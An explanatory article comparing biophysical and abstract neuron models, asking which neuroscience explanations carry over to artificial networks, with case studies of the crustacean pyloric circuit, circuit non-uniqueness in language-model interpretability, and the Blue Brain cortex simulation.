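# Biophysical and abstract models of the brain, and which of their explanations hold for artificial neural networks

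## Two kinds of brain model and three kinds of explanation

Computational neuroscience builds mathematical models of nerve cells and the networks they form. Each model is a set of equations whose quantities stand for something in a nervous system, and researchers usually solve the equations on a computer. Models differ most in how much biological detail they include. A biophysical model has variables for physical features of nerve cells, such as the voltage across the cell's membrane, the pores that let charged atoms through, the branches that collect signals, and the contacts between cells. An abstract network model leaves all of these out. It consists of simple units that sum weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the total, and its builders mostly judge it by whether the network can do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph.

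The line between biophysical and abstract models is not sharp. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (Ramezanian-Panahi, Abrevaya and colleagues, 2022) counts everything from models of a single squid nerve fibre to simulations of a whole cortex as biophysical, and notes that the large simulations have to simplify more. It distinguishes these from models borrowed from physics, which reproduce a rhythm without specifying the tissue that produces it, and from data-driven models, which learn to reproduce recordings with little prior knowledge of biology.

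Artificial neural networks, including those in today's language models, belong with the abstract models. Because of this similarity, people may apply findings about brains to AI systems. An explanation from neuroscience sometimes holds for an AI system too, depending on what it explains and which facts it relies on. Judging this requires knowing what the different models of a neuron contain.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

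A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its membrane separates two salty fluids, with more potassium inside the cell and more sodium outside. Both elements are present as ions, atoms that carry an electric charge. At rest, the voltage inside a typical neuron is about 65 millivolts (mV, thousandths of a volt) lower than outside. Proteins called ion channels form pores in the membrane, and many of them open or close depending on the voltage across it.

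If enough positive charge enters the cell, the voltage passes a threshold, rises by about 100 mV and falls back within a millisecond or two. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to its contacts with other cells, the synapses. There the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell. Some synapses push the receiving cell towards its threshold (excitation) and others push it away from it (inhibition). Most synapses are on the dendrites, the branches that collect a neuron's input.

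A spike is close to all-or-nothing. Stronger input generally produces more spikes, not bigger ones, so neuroscientists often summarise a neuron's output by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second.

### Three models of one neuron

The classic biophysical model comes from the giant axon of the squid, a fibre about half a millimetre across, which is wide enough for an electrode to be inserted along its inside. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, relied on the voltage clamp. In a living axon the voltage changes the membrane's permeability and the permeability changes the voltage, so cause and effect are hard to separate. The clamp breaks this loop by electronically holding the voltage at a chosen value while the experimenter records the current. Experiments in sea water with choline in place of sodium helped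 show which part of the current each ion carried.

From these records they built one equation for the current through a patch of membrane:

$$I = C_M\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K\, n^4 (V - V_K) + \bar g_{Na}\, m^3 h\, (V - V_{Na}) + \bar g_l\, (V - V_l)$$

Here $I$ is the total current per unit area and $V$ is the membrane voltage. The first term on the right is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor; $C_M$ is the membrane's capacitance and $dV/dt$ is how fast the voltage changes. The other three terms are ion currents: potassium, sodium, and a small leak that is mostly chloride. Each is a conductance (how easily the ions cross the membrane) multiplied by a driving force, which is the difference between $V$ and the voltage at which that current reverses direction ($V_K$, $V_{Na}$ or $V_l$). The constants $\bar g_K$, $\bar g_{Na}$ and $\bar g_l$ are the maximum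 conductances. Models of this form, in which each type of channel carries a current that depends on its conductance and the voltage, are called conductance-based models.

That leaves $n$, $m$ and $h$, numbers between 0 and 1 that act as gates. Each follows a rule of the same shape:

$$\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha_n(1-n) - \beta_n n$$

The rate $\alpha_n$ at which closed gates open and the rate $\beta_n$ at which open gates close depend only on the voltage at that instant. The gate $n$ controls the potassium current, while $m$ switches the sodium current on and $h$ switches it off. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit the shape of their data. After a jump in voltage the potassium conductance rises with a delay, but when the voltage returns to rest it falls without one, and the fourth power of a simple exponential reproduces both. They remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted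 better but was not worth the trouble.

In the equations, a spike begins when a small rise in voltage quickly opens the $m$ gates. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more $m$ gates. Meanwhile $h$ falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and $n$ rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. For a short while afterwards, $h$ is still low and $n$ is still high, so a second spike is hard to start. The threshold follows from the equations and doesn't have to be added separately. In the calculations, a sudden displacement of 7 mV set off a full spike, while one of 6 mV died away.

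The model's most impressive success was predicting the speed of the travelling spike. Hodgkin and Huxley guessed a speed, solved the equation step by step, and corrected the guess until the calculated voltage returned to rest instead of running off towards plus or minus infinity. This gave 18.8 metres per second, compared with the 21.2 they measured in the same fibre. Every constant in the equations came from clamp experiments or direct measurements of the fibre, and none had been adjusted to fit a moving spike. However, the calculated peaks were too sharp, and the model moved too much potassium across the membrane with each impulse, for which they had no satisfactory explanation.

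The equation describes one fibre from one animal. It has no dendrites or synapses, and no pumps to restore the sodium and potassium that leak across the membrane. It also has no channel proteins, because in 1952 nobody knew what the pores were. Ramezanian-Panahi and colleagues report more than 300 known ion channel types, each with gates that a full model would have to track, so modellers of large networks look for models that need less computation.

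The usual choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is in fact the older model: Börgers, in *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, traces it to Louis Lapicque in 1907. It keeps the voltage and throws out the gates:

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{V_{rest} - V}{R} + I(t)$$

$I(t)$ is the input current, $C$ the membrane's capacitance, $R$ its resistance, and $V_{rest}$ the resting voltage. Input charges the cell, and the first term on the right drains it back towards rest, which is why the model is called "leaky". The equation determines when a spike should happen but doesn't produce one, so when $V$ reaches a threshold, the modeller records a spike and resets the voltage.

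That level of detail is often enough. Take a neuron whose threshold lies 15 mV above rest, which resets to rest after firing, and for which the product $RC$ is 10 milliseconds. A steady current that would raise the voltage by 14 mV never makes it fire. A current that would raise it by 20 mV makes it fire every 13.9 milliseconds, or about 72 times a second, and one that would raise it by 30 mV makes it fire about 144 times a second. Naud and Gerstner, in *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, defend this level of description for studying coding or computation, since such questions do not require every detail of ion flow. The model does not explain why there is a threshold, and it omits the shape of the spike and, in its basic version, the spatial layout of the cell. It falls between the biophysical and abstract families because its voltage represents a real voltage but its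 threshold rule does not represent any particular part of the cell.

In that example, there is no output below a certain input, and above it the rate rises with the input. The rate unit keeps this input-output curve but leaves out everything that produces it.

$$r = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are the outputs of other units. Each $w_i$ is a positive or negative weight that represents the strength of a synapse, and $b$ is a bias that shifts the point at which the unit becomes active. The function $f$ is fixed; a common choice outputs zero if the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. With this function, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2 has a total of 0.2, so it outputs 0.2. Artificial networks arrange such units, or close variants, in layers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well.

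In this basic form the unit has no voltage and no spikes, and it involves time only if the designer feeds its output back in at a later step. A rate unit represents two spike trains identically if they have the same rate but different timing. It can also excite one target and inhibit another, which most real neurons do not do directly. In a model of the brain $r$ stands for a firing rate, but in a language model it is a number that later layers use and does not stand for anything biological.

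### Marr's levels, and what each kind of explanation covers

A neuroscientist who asks why a neuron fired may be asking about sodium, about what the neuron was signalling, or about why an animal would have such a neuron. In 1982, the vision researcher David Marr sorted such questions into three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and why that is the right problem. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the system encodes its inputs and outputs and what steps turn one into the other. The implementation level concerns the physical mechanism that carries out those steps.

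Each level has its own kind of explanation. An implementation explanation describes which physical parts produce a behaviour and how. An algorithmic explanation gives the steps, representations or dynamics by which a system solves a task, whatever the system is made of. An optimisation explanation addresses the "why" in Marr's computational level by showing that a property of a system is the best solution to a task under stated constraints.

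An implementation explanation of how a reader finds a word in a printed dictionary of 60,000 entries would include her fingers, the paper, the binding that holds the pages in order, and eyes that can read small type. It explains why she has trouble in bad light or when two pages stick together.

The algorithmic explanation describes the steps of her search without mentioning her fingers. She opens the book in the middle, checks whether her word comes before or after the entry she sees, ignores the half that cannot contain it, and repeats the process on the other half. A computer can search a sorted list by the same steps. The method depends on the entries being in alphabetical order, so it would fail if the pages were shuffled, even in good light.

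An optimisation explanation of why she halves the book instead of reading from the front is that no other method guarantees finding the word in fewer looks, if all she learns from each look is whether the word is earlier, later or found. Halving takes at most sixteen looks for 60,000 entries, while reading from the front could take 60,000. The explanation depends on the task (find one word), on what is being minimised (the number of looks) and on the constraint (each look reveals only the order). If these change, the best method changes too. For example, a reader who knows that words beginning with "y" come near the end will open the book there and need fewer looks than the halving method, because she has information that the constraint left out.

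Showing that a solution is best does not explain how a system came to use it. The dictionary reader might have learned halving at school or worked it out over years of crosswords, but the proof that halving is best could not by itself have given her the habit. An optimisation explanation of a brain or a network therefore needs some process, such as evolution, learning or training, that could have pushed the system towards the best solution. It also needs a task identified on independent grounds, because almost any property can be optimal for something if the task and constraints are chosen freely.

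*Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (Thompson, 2021) draws a related distinction. Neuroscientists mostly look for constitutive explanations, which describe the parts at work while something happens. Machine-learning researchers more often look for etiological explanations, which describe the history that produced a system, including its architecture, its training data and the quantity that training minimised. Thompson attributes some of the disagreement over artificial networks as brain models to this mismatch. A trained network may provide a good explanation of how an ability could arise but little information about the parts that carry it out.

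### The dispute over detail

Many philosophers of neuroscience, called mechanists, hold that to explain a phenomenon is to describe the mechanism behind it: the parts, what they do, and how they are organised. This view comes close to requiring that a model of the brain mention ion channels, which seems odd if a dictionary search can be explained well without mentioning paper.

Kaplan (2011), in *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience*, applied this view to mathematical models through a requirement called model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. The variables in a model must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. For Kaplan, a model explains to the extent that it meets this requirement. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory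 Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, state more strictly that a model without a plausible mapping only redescribes the phenomenon.

The best reason to accept 3M is that a wrong model can fit the data. In earlier work, Hodgkin and Huxley had supposed that a negatively charged molecule carries sodium across the membrane. The curve they calculated from this idea agreed reasonably well with the sodium currents they observed at one early moment after a change in voltage. But the moving carriers would themselves produce a current. Later experiments showed that sodium current takes time to build up, which on the carrier theory meant that a large outward current should come first, and none appeared. Someone who cared only about the fit of the original curve would have had no reason to look for that outward current.

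Hodgkin and Huxley also wrote that equations of a very different form would probably have done as well, and that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had pictured while writing them. Mechanists consider their 1952 model at best a sketch, which became a full explanation only as later researchers found the ion channels and worked out how voltage opens them.

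The same worry applies to any model whose main strength is prediction. Thompson notes that "explain" also has a statistical meaning in neuroscience, where a model "explains" the share of the variation in a recording that it can predict. A network could do very well by this measure without explaining why the neurons respond as they do.

In the opposing camp, the philosophers Robert Batterman and Collin Rice distinguish asking why something happens in one particular system from asking why it happens in many systems that have little in common physically. They argue that the details on which the systems differ are irrelevant to the second question, and that a good answer shows why those details make no difference. A model that does this is a minimal model, and on their account it explains because it leaves those details out.

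*Dynamical Models and Explanation* (Ross, 2015) discusses a case from neuroscience. Many neurons with quite different sets of channels share a pattern of response called Class I excitability, in which they begin to fire at a very low rate and then speed up smoothly as the input current grows. Mathematicians can reduce the detailed models of all these cells to a single equation, the Ermentrout–Kopell model, using transformations that preserve the qualitative behaviour. The reduction shows why the cells behave alike, which a complete list of the channels in any one of them would not do.

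Mazviita Chirimuuta built a second case on a computation called normalisation. Some cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to a vertical bar and less strongly when a horizontal bar lies across it, even though the horizontal bar alone does little to them. A simple formula captures this:

$$\bar E_i = \frac{E_i}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j E_j}$$

A cell's response is its own drive $E_i$ divided by the sum of a constant $\sigma^2$ and the total drive of the local population, including the cell itself. If the constant is 1 and the cell's drive is 9, its response is 0.9 when its neighbours have no drive and 0.47 when they have a combined drive of 9.

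Physiologists proposed a mechanism for this, a type of inhibition that lets excitatory current drain out of the cell. If they were right, a drug that blocks the inhibitory transmitter GABA should have abolished the effect, but it did not. The formula has since been found to fit the retina, the fruit fly's sense of smell and several other systems, apparently through different mechanisms. Chirimuuta concludes that these systems share a computation, and that they share it because it uses signals efficiently. Neighbouring sensory neurons tend to carry the same information, and dividing their responses by the pooled activity makes those responses more independent. This is an optimisation explanation, and it does not require the biophysics to be the same in every system.

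On the mechanists' side, *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the step from "many mechanisms" to "a separate kind of explanation". Several mechanisms may simply call for several mechanistic explanations. The GABA experiment also slightly supports the mechanists, since only a version of the model that named a mechanism could fail such a test. Lange (2015) argues in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that Batterman and Rice's account threatens to collapse into the view they oppose, on which a model explains because it shares relevant features with its target. If the minimal model works because it shares some structure with the neurons, then there is a coarse mapping between them.

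Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. Ross reports that Kaplan and Craver hold both that a model must map onto a mechanism and that it explains better as it includes more of the relevant detail. The second claim is weaker. The 1952 equations leave out channel proteins, which is partly why modellers can use equations of the same form for neurons whose channels differ from the squid's. The first claim is harder to dismiss when the question is how a particular system works. Someone who wants to know what a drug will do to a squid axon, for example, needs variables that stand for things the drug can affect. The claim is much less convincing when the question is why different systems behave alike. Philosophers have since extended the mapping requirement to trained networks, in a version called 3M++.

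Thompson's practical solution is to attach a scope to every question. "Why do neurons tuned to one category appear?" can be a question about rodents, about one network design, or about brains and artificial networks together, and the answer should leave out only what varies within that scope. A model therefore can't be faulted for lacking ion channels when the scope includes systems that have none. But anyone who chooses the wider scope has to show that the same reason operates in all the systems covered. Chirimuuta herself has become wary on this point. Figdor writes in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, a commentary on Chirimuuta's later book *The Brain Abstracted*, that the book mainly targets computational neuroscience and is concerned with what goes wrong when scientists take their own simplifications literally.

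### Testing whether an explanation carries over

An explanation of a brain also holds for an artificial system when the facts it relies on are true of that system. We can test this by listing those facts and checking each one. Resemblance between the two systems is not enough, and neither is shared vocabulary such as "neuron".

The three kinds of explanation tend to depend on different facts. An implementation explanation depends on physical parts that an artificial network usually lacks. An algorithmic explanation depends on representations and steps, so somebody has to look inside the network to check for them. Some neuroscientists expect these checks to succeed, because they think few biological details shape the algorithm. An optimisation explanation depends on a task, a cost function, some constraints and a process that drives the system towards the optimum. Some of these are easier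 to check in a machine than in an animal, because engineers know what quantity they trained the network to optimise.

The Hodgkin–Huxley account of the spike makes a clear first case.

| Fact the explanation relies on | Squid giant axon | Network of rate units |
|---|---|---|
| A membrane stores charge, so current changes its voltage over time | True | False: a unit has no membrane and no voltage |
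| Sodium and potassium have different concentrations on the two sides | True | False: there are no ions |
| The conductance to each ion depends on the voltage | True | False: there are no conductances, and the function $f$ is fixed |
| Sodium conductance rises quickly and shuts off; potassium conductance rises more slowly | True | False |
| The output is a brief, nearly all-or-nothing pulse | True | False: the output is a number, often on a continuous scale |

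Nothing on the list applies to artificial neural networks, so the explanation does not carry over to them. This limit on its scope does not weaken the evidence for it, and it remains one of the best-supported explanations in biology.

The voltages in a chip that runs an artificial network belong to the hardware, not to the network. Engineers can move a trained network to a chip of a different design and get the same outputs, apart from rounding differences. An axon, by contrast, could not produce a spike if its sodium channels were replaced with something that doesn't respond to voltage.

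The Hodgkin–Huxley explanation also fails for simulated networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which spike because a programmer wrote a threshold rule, not because a sodium current feeds on itself. It partly holds for a simulation of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations themselves. There, the voltage runs away past threshold for the reason the equations give, because the same dependencies connect the simulated quantities. But the simulation has no ions. An isolated squid axon slowly runs down as sodium leaks in and potassium leaks out, while the simulated axon can fire forever because its $V_{Na}$ and $V_K$ are constants.

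## A crustacean stomach circuit with many parameter settings for one rhythm

Hodgkin and Huxley's equation describes one type of nerve fibre, the squid giant axon. Modelling a whole circuit this way requires a value for every type of channel in every cell and for every synapse between cells. These values differ between animals, so it is not obvious which animal's values to use. Work on a small circuit that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters has shown that very different sets of values can produce nearly the same behaviour, and that the average of those sets may fail to produce it.

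### The pyloric rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that controls the movements of a crustacean's stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of spikes that contracts the pylorus, a part of the stomach. In each cycle, a pacemaker group fires a burst of spikes, then the lateral pyloric neuron (LP) fires, then the pyloric neurons (PY). The pacemaker group consists of one anterior burster neuron (AB) and two pyloric dilator neurons (PD), which fire almost together because current flows directly between them. In recordings from 99 lobsters, a cycle took 1.5 seconds on average, with LP starting 0.8 seconds and PY 1.1 seconds after PD.

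All the synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, so LP and PY fire by rebounding from inhibition rather than being excited by another cell. The pacemaker group bursts without any input and inhibits LP and PY while it fires. This lowers their voltage, which opens channels that let positive charge in, so both cells start firing once the inhibition lifts. LP recovers first because most of its inhibition comes through a fast synapse from AB, while most of PY's comes through a slower synapse from the PD neurons and outlasts the burst. When PY starts firing, it inhibits LP, and the next pacemaker burst silences both.

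The circuit suits experiments because it has few cells, and researchers can find the same cell, such as the single LP neuron, in every animal. They can also easily tell whether the rhythm is normal.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

In 2004 the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder reduced the circuit to three model cells, one for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Each was a conductance-based model with eight currents, compared with three in the squid axon. They wanted to know how many different settings of the conductances would produce the rhythm, whereas modelers usually stopped after finding one.

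They chose five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY. Each version behaved like the real cell does when it is cut off from the others, but their conductances differed widely. The sodium conductance of the pacemaker versions, for example, varied fourfold. They also gave each of the seven synapses one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (nS, a unit of conductance). At 100 nS a synapse almost dictates the voltage of the receiving cell. The pacemaker, LP and four of the synapses had five options each, while PY and the three synapses onto it had six, which gives

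$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits. Simulating all of them took several months.

About 4 million of the circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order with a pause after the pacemaker burst. A stricter test required each of 15 measurements, such as the length of each burst, to fall within two standard deviations of the lobster average, and 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, passed. These percentages depend on which values the modellers chose to try, so the spread of the working circuits is more informative. All 150 combinations of model cells could produce the rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of the working circuits, and it is weak in real animals too.

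Synapse strengths still varied widely among circuits that matched more closely. A total of 633 circuits came within 10% of one circuit with a medium-speed rhythm on all 15 measurements, and across them most synapses ranged from absent to very strong.

Biologists call it degeneracy when many different sets of parts or parameters produce the same behaviour. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic example, since several DNA "words" can specify the same amino acid. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* attributes degeneracy in neural circuits to their having many more parameters than their output has dimensions. The 2004 model needs 31 maximum conductances, 24 in the cells and seven at the synapses. The 15 measurements can all be calculated from six numbers: the length of the cycle and the five times at which a burst starts or stops. Six numbers are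 too few to determine 31 conductances, so some variation had to be possible, but simulations were needed to show how much.

Despite this degeneracy, almost 98% of the circuits failed the strict test. The parameter values have to suit each other, and some circuits with identical synapses produced completely different rhythms because their cells differed. In working circuits, the pacemaker tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one onto LP, and a strong slow one onto PY, an arrangement that lets LP recover first.

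Trying every combination becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) trained an artificial network on simulated data to estimate which parameter settings are consistent with a recording (*Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*). They applied this method to the pyloric circuit, where it let them search cell and synapse parameters together instead of choosing from a small pool of ready-made cells.

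### Why the average of working settings can fail

Suppose a circuit has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and works when $xy = 1$. One animal has (0.5, 2) and another has (2, 0.5), so both circuits work. Averaging their parameters gives (1.25, 1.25), whose product is 1.56, so a circuit with the average settings doesn't work. The working settings lie on a curve, and the average of two points on a curve generally lies off it.

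Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same thing in a model neuron with five voltage-dependent conductances. They built 2,000 versions with randomly chosen maximum conductances and picked out the 164 that fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

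Two of the conductances explain why. To fire a second spike within a burst, the cell needs enough potassium current to bring the voltage down after the first spike and enough sodium current to start the second. A cell that is short of either fires only once. One of the one-spike neurons had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20 (in millisiemens per square centimetre), and another had 50 and 100. On a graph of the two conductances, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm where sodium is low and another where potassium is low. Their average, with sodium at 283 and potassium at 38, lies between the arms, where there is enough of both for further spikes. Of 500 extra models drawn from within one standard deviation of the average, only 28% fired a single spike.

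Someone who measured sodium in one batch of cells and potassium in another would see only that each tends to be low. The L shape appears when both are measured in the same cell. In the same study, averaging worked for neurons that fired two or more spikes per burst, but the averages and standard deviations did not indicate where it would fail.

### Whether real animals differ as much as the models

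The simulations show that a lobster's circuit could have any of many settings, but not that the settings differ much between real lobsters, since development might steer every animal to roughly the same one. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues objected that the 2004 study had not established that real circuits vary so much, and questioned whether a database of models was the right way to find out. They concluded from their own experiments and models that the matter was still open.

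The objection is logically right, and only measurements can answer it. Golowasch and colleagues had already measured three potassium conductances in one identified neuron in 22 crabs, and each varied about three- to fourfold. Marder's laboratory later recorded the rhythm in 69 crabs. The cycle lasted from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each cell started and stopped firing at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every crab. In 22 crabs, the strengths of the two pacemaker synapses onto LP had standard deviations of about 33% and 40% of their averages. Crabs with a strong fast synapse tended to have a weak slow one, so the total strength varied less than the strength of either synapse. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) gives a two- to sixfold range across animals for any given parameter.

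Each crab has two PD neurons of the same cell type, which provide a check on measurement error. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports that the activity of one channel gene varied three- to fourfold between crabs but matched closely between the two PD neurons of each crab. If measurement error had caused the variation between crabs, the two neurons within each crab would have differed as well.

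Heat provides more indirect evidence. It speeds up different channels by different amounts, so it disturbs every part of the circuit at once. Marder reports that the pyloric rhythm in crabs continues from 7 to 23 °C, speeding up as the temperature rises. At higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal. This would be expected if circuits that look alike at normal temperatures have different conductances, though a crab's history also matters, since animals from warmer seas tolerate more heat.

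Real circuits vary, but the measured ranges are much narrower than those of the working models, in which some synaptic conductances ranged from 0 to 100 nS. Some of the variation may also be in parameters that hardly matter. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) report that the parameters with the greatest influence on timing varied least between animals. They also looked for signs that crabs match the synaptic input to LP to its own channels, and found no linear correlation between the two. The sceptics are therefore partly right. Animals clearly differ, but the full range of the 2004 models is not a description of lobsters.

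### Which changes break the rhythm

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 study in eLife, tested how far the conductances in the pyloric model can change before the rhythm fails. The study used a search method modelled on natural selection to find 100 settings of the model that all produced a normal rhythm. It then changed either the conductances of all the synapses or those of all the cells' own channels by random amounts, and used a trained classifier to judge whether the rhythm had survived. The largest changes could remove a conductance or double it.

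In all 100 models, changing the cells' own conductances disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synapses by the same percentage. Part of this difference may arise because the test changed every conductance in a group at once, and each model has 27 conductances inside its cells but only seven synapses. In two of the models, the researchers also varied conductances two at a time, and the rhythm again survived over a larger share of the range when both were synaptic.

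The researchers point out that every synapse in this circuit is inhibitory. An inhibitory synapse can only pull the voltage down to a certain level, so strengthening it further has less and less effect. Circuits with many excitatory synapses may behave differently, and the cortex would need its own study. By contrast, *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* proposes that differences between individual leeches' heartbeat circuits come mainly from their synapses. But what makes two healthy animals differ need not be what would most easily break the rhythm in either.

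### What carries over to artificial networks

The explanation of how the rhythm arises does not apply to a network of rate units, because it relies on channels that open at low voltage, cells that rebound from inhibition, and synapses that act at different speeds. The eLife result does not apply either, because a rate unit has no channels of its own to compare with its connections.

Degeneracy requires only that there are more parameters than the behaviour can determine, and that the parameters can compensate for one another. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes small circuits of abstract units, without ion channels, that also produce the pyloric rhythm. In a set of these circuits with very similar timing, seven of the 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

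The $xy = 1$ example has an exact counterpart in an artificial network unit with one incoming weight $x$, one outgoing weight $y$ and no bias. The unit outputs zero if its total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. If both weights are positive, a positive input $s$ becomes $xy \cdot s$ after the outgoing weight is applied. The weights (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5) therefore give the same output for every input, while their average multiplies positive inputs by 1.56.

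For AI, the more important question is whether evidence about a network's behaviour can single out one explanation of what happens inside it. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the features, circuits and algorithms inside trained artificial networks. A circuit here is a set of connected components said to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by intervening on the network. For example, they disable everything outside the circuit to see whether the network still does the task, or alter the circuit to see whether the behaviour changes. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues applied tests of this kind to networks that were trained on toy tasks and small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several different circuits passed, and a single circuit could also have several interpretations.

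### Many circuits in one language model

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes the result of Méloux and colleagues and asks a similar question about language models. A demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted the study. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", but removing 18 random ones did not. A "neuron" here is a number that the model computes in one of its layers. The demonstration shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are needed or whether removing a different group would also change the answer.

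Yavuz used two-step questions. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, for example, a model has to get from the tower to France and then from France to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the ones they have when the model answers the first step alone. This usually made the model favour the intermediate answer, such as "France", over the correct one. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

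| Model | Questions tested | Answer flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flipped it | Questions where two non-overlapping subsets each flipped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 |

Twelve randomly chosen neurons never flipped an answer. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group of 12 selected neurons did, two sets of neurons with no member in common could each flip it. These alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the results. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so there may be more alternatives elsewhere in the model.

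Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that an intervention with a large effect can still mislead. In a small model answering questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, with no sign that they held information about any particular city.

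The closest comparison with the crustacean work is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026). They studied copying in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this task, a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C should continue with D. They tested five conditions, which were four bands of the model's vocabulary, from rare words and word fragments to common ones, and a mixed sample. To find circuits, they used a program that goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. They ran it three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

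The circuits for rare words differed from those for common words and were larger, but this doesn't show that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other frequency bands, the connections that had seemed special to one band helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

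A test that finds no difference might be too weak to detect one. To check this, small models were trained on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the same method did detect the difference. The method could still miss very small effects in the copying task, or specialisation at a finer level than whole components.

They also found that a common way of testing circuits hides the problem by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the program had rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

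Bayat Makou and colleagues compare their result to degeneracy in biology, and the comparison holds in one useful respect. Many of the working pyloric circuits have different conductances but share an explanation, which is that LP recovers from inhibition before PY. In the copying task, too, different sets of connections seem to carry out the same computation. An algorithmic explanation may therefore be more secure than a list of parts. Modellers face similar problems of non-uniqueness when they fit a fly's visual system to its wiring diagram, as do researchers when they extract features from language models.

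In other respects the parallel is weak. Two lobsters can have the same rhythm and different conductances, and recording the rhythm will not reveal which conductances either one has. A language model has one set of weights, and anyone with access to the model can read them all. It is still uncertain which simplified description of those weights to accept. Some of the variety among these descriptions comes from the program that looks for circuits, which has to choose between connections that can substitute for each other.

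The uncertainty is also much easier to deal with in an artificial network, because researchers can restore the network exactly after every intervention and try thousands of combinations on it. Each of the crab experiments measured only a few conductances per animal. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the circuit search several times, keeping the connections that appear in most runs, and testing each circuit under every condition before concluding that circuits with different structures use different mechanisms.

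## Simulating a piece of cortex in biophysical detail

The 2004 model of the pyloric circuit had three cells and 31 maximum conductances. In 2005, the neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss university EPFL to model the mammalian cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, in similar biophysical detail. According to *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* (van Gerven, 2017), the reasoning behind such projects is that biophysically realistic models may eventually reproduce the brain's ability to process information. A third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex contains about 31,000 neurons. Nobody can measure every channel and synapse in that much tissue, so the project had to infer most of them from a small sample.

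### From recordings to a circuit

Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex that processes touch from the hind limb in two-week-old rats. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of this tissue and stained the cells to make their branches visible. The stain was good enough in 2,052 cells to sort them by shape into 55 types, and the team traced 1,009 cells in three dimensions. Slicing cuts branches off, so a program added the missing ends to the traced cells. It then made more model cells by slightly varying the branch angles and lengths.

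To decide how many neurons to place, they counted those in stained tissue and found about 109,000 per cubic millimetre. Published counts ranged from 40,000 to 80,000, too low to account for the number of synapses. The finished circuit had about 31,000 neurons, 87% of them excitatory.
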